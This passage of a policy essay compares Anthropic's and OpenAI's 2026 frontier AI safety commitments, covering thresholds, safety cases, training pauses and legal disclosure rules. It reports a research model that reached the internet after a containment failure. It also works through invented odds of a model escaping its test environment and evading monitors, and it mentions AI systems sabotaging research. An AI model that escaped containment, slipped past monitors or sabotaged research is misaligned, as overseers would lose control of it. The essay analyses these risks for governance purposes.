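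Suppose that computing power becomes scarce, and that progress without AI researchers would slow from 9-fold a year to 3-fold. AI researchers bring it back up to 9-fold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, each year now brings as much progress as two years would have without them. They have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the pace is the same as before. Anthropic decided in July that such a case would not cross the threshold. It reasoned that progress would probably continue at the same pace rather than accelerate, and that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement.

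That is a sensible account of one danger, but the same threshold also determines which models are "highly capable", and the promises to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review depend on that classification. In the example, AI systems would be doing a large share of the research and have many chances to sabotage it, but neither promise to delay would apply unless the models could also replace the entire research staff. A company that uses one definition for several purposes can change several obligations by editing that definition.

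### Deciding about the Mythos models

Anthropic's decisions on Claude Mythos Preview in April and Claude Mythos 5 in June show how the new policy works in practice. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decisions. A Risk Report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rival models pose similar risks anyway.

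A new model doesn't need its own Risk Report, but if it is significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic must publish an analysis of how it changes the risks, usually in the system card released with it. When an outside review of a Risk Report is required, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and hopes eventually to receive them before the board sees the report. A model can therefore be on the market before any outsider has published a review of the company's reasoning. METR's review of the February report appeared after Opus 4.6 was in use.

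Anthropic's system cards call the threshold for known weapons CB-1 and the threshold for new kinds of weapons CB-2. The company's doubt about whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1 made little difference, because it applied the protections regardless. It judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but considered that judgment less clear than earlier ones.

Under the old policy, that doubt could have stopped the release, because Anthropic had to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show otherwise. The equivalent weapons threshold in 2025 required safeguards beyond ASL-3, which Anthropic had never fully defined. The old policy might not have stopped the release, since a judgment that was "much less clear" might still have met the standard and the two thresholds are worded differently. But Anthropic would have had to argue that its doubt was small enough, whereas under the new policy it could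 publish the doubt and release the model.

Under the new policy, crossing the threshold also has less serious consequences for Anthropic. If Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic's plan called for extending ASL-3-style protections to more uses of the model and advising policymakers on how to detect the threat. That is far less onerous than halting until it had built defenses against a government. The company therefore has less reason to bias its judgment and more reason to admit doubt, but the public also gets less protection if a model does cross the threshold.

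The timing is also awkward, because the new wording of CB-2 took effect on May 26 and Anthropic published its judgment on Mythos 5 in June. The company gave a reason for the change but did not say whether it had already begun testing the model.

### OpenAI's move toward safety cases

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on August 18, 2026, while dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face and the doubts about Astra, that it would extend its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI had revised it in 2025 but kept the first version's basic scheme of High and Critical capabilities.

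Anthropic responded that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, it pointed to a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause while its safeguards held. Anthropic's aim may not have changed, but the 2026 policy lacks the 2025 policy's promise to stop, and a risk report has replaced the threshold.

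On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an organized, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators have long used safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

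*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure. The documentation must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors it. In a dissenting report, someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not respond to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

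These guidelines would apply whether or not a model was Critical, so on this point they are stricter than the old framework, which required a halt only after such a finding. They are also a better safeguard when there is doubt than a single official's judgment, because one unconvinced leader can stop a run. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and none of them is required to use it. OpenAI called the guidelines initial and was still working on the framework that would formalize them. Until it commits to that text, nobody can say whether the new rules require everything the old ones did.

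By November 18, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal use, and public release. Training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The company also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a containment failure gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases during that pause.

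#### Where the doubt comes back

A safety case depends on whether the developer has a good argument that the model is safe enough, not on whether the model has crossed a threshold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as a way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough, both when they build it and when they release it. The developer can argue that the model is too weak to do harm, that the safeguards would prevent the harm, or some combination of the two, so it no longer needs a definite answer about whether the model has the capability.

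Doubt about capability can still enter the argument through one of its assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that is good at hacking, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model will try to break out of its test environment during the run. If the model's cyber ability is below Critical, the environment fails in 5% of attempts and the monitors miss 10% of those failures. The chance of an undetected breakout is then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.05%. If the model is Critical, the environment fails in 50% of attempts and the monitors miss 80% of those failures, because a model that can defeat one defense can often defeat the other. The chance is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 4%.

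All these figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the disputed question. Suppose the developer may start the run only if the overall risk is below 0.5%.

| Reviewer's estimate that the model is Critical | Chance of an undetected breakout | Can the run start? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13% | Yes |
| 20% | 0.84% | No |
| 60% | 2.4% | No |

The reviewers accept the same argument and the same figures for every safeguard, but they still disagree about the run, as they did after the saturated test.

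The developer can avoid this problem by making a safety case that would hold even if the model were Critical. If the developer strengthens the environment until a Critical model would escape in only 5% of attempts, the risk falls to 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.4%. All three reviewers can then approve the run without agreeing about the model. This is the advantage of a safety case over a threshold, but a developer gets it only by designing its safeguards for the worse possibility.

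But the developer has to find out how often the environment fails, and its testers can only report that they failed to break out. A stronger model might succeed, so this evidence has the same weakness as any other negative result. OpenAI hardened and attacked its own research systems in August, and a model still reached the internet in September. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges the related problem that if a policy asks for "a strong argument" instead of a specific safeguard, people can disagree about whether an argument is strong.

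### Whether a rewritten promise was ever a promise

Anthropic's critics can argue that the point of promising in advance is to bind a company when it would rather not comply, and that Anthropic kept its promise to pause only while models were weak and the promise required nothing of it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy that set out what it had to do if it could not rule that threshold out. That threshold required little that Anthropic had not already done, but the next ones required safeguards that it did not have.

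Rewriting a safety commitment affects more than the company that made it. Suppose a developer would lose 5 units of value by pausing and 2 units, in trust, by openly rewriting its policy. It will rewrite the policy rather than pause, and will comply only when it would lose less than 2 units by doing so. The promise then protects the public only when the developer has little to gain by abandoning it, and people who relied on it when the developer had more to gain were mistaken. Governments may also have put off regulation partly because companies had promised to regulate themselves.

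Defenders reply that a promise tied to a threshold protects nobody if the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it. The company will break the promise by accident or interpret it away. They consider an honest account of the company's doubts more useful than a show of certainty. They also argue that one company can't bind the rest. In version 3.0, Anthropic warned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

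The point about rivals is a good reason to limit an unconditional promise to pause. But Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise. It could have written a narrower exception, such as a promise to pause unless it could show that a rival with an equally capable model lacked comparable safeguards. That would cover the case the defenders worry about, and Anthropic would still have to pause when the evidence was unclear. Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to delay only if there is clear evidence that it is ahead or strong evidence that its competitors are safe.

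The argument about rules that nobody can apply is weaker, because Anthropic had applied the old policy to Opus 4 when it was unsure about the model. The safeguards it added then are still the basis of its protections. Anthropic could no longer accept the prospect of applying the same rule at a level for which the safeguards did not exist.

A developer could keep the option to rewrite its commitment but make rewriting less attractive. If a weaker text applied only to models whose testing had not yet begun, the developer in the example would still have to bear the 5 units for its current model. It would then have a reason to correct a bad rule early, before it knew which models the rule would affect.

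### A threshold for the whole industry

If one company cannot bind the rest, the obvious remedy is a commitment they all share. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for "evolving limits" on how capable AI systems become relative to people, and for requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the companies to agree on these limits.

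The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer and would remove the excuse that rivals are not bound. But it does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh on a first draft, since requiring developers to prove that people can monitor their models would be a real limit. The objection does apply to the word "evolving", because if the companies control the limits, they can jointly agree to change them, as Anthropic did on its own.

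OpenAI also has a possible way to measure when a model reaches a threshold. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better: a model that gives the correct next word a probability of one in four each time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a probability of one in two has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures although they would help its competitors. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agreed that the field needs better measures and called perplexity a good candidate.

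Perplexity is less likely to saturate than an exam, because a model can keep improving at prediction for a long time before only the unpredictable part of the text is left. It could therefore keep separating new models from old ones. But it measures general ability, and no perplexity score marks the point at which a model can help someone make a weapon. It also describes a model before the later training and tools that can make that model far more dangerous. To compare companies fairly, testers would need text that every model can be scored on and no company has trained on.

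OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests. The score would be most useful for deciding when a closer examination is due, but the developer and its reviewers could not use it to settle the argument that follows.

### What the law requires when a policy changes

Two sets of legal rules already cover changes to these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice asks signatories to log how and why they changed their frameworks, and to give the EU's AI Office access to the new version within five business days.

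These rules make it hard for a company to weaken its framework in secret, but neither bars it from doing so openly. A company that drops a promise meets California's requirement for changes if it publishes an honest explanation. Because a company must keep any promise that remains in its published framework, the law gives it another reason to remove promises it expects to have trouble keeping.

The companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses these laws mainly through a Frontier Compliance Framework and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not meant to cover every legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the same purpose on May 28, though it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework's risk assessments apply to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models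 it uses internally. Promises about training, the subject of OpenAI's September guidelines, fall largely outside the framework. A company may therefore be able to withdraw a voluntary promise without changing the text that a regulator can enforce.

California's deadline also runs from the date of the change, so a company could adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it, and publish its reasons up to a month after the change. Anthropic's policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. Neither rule gives outsiders time to object before the new terms apply.
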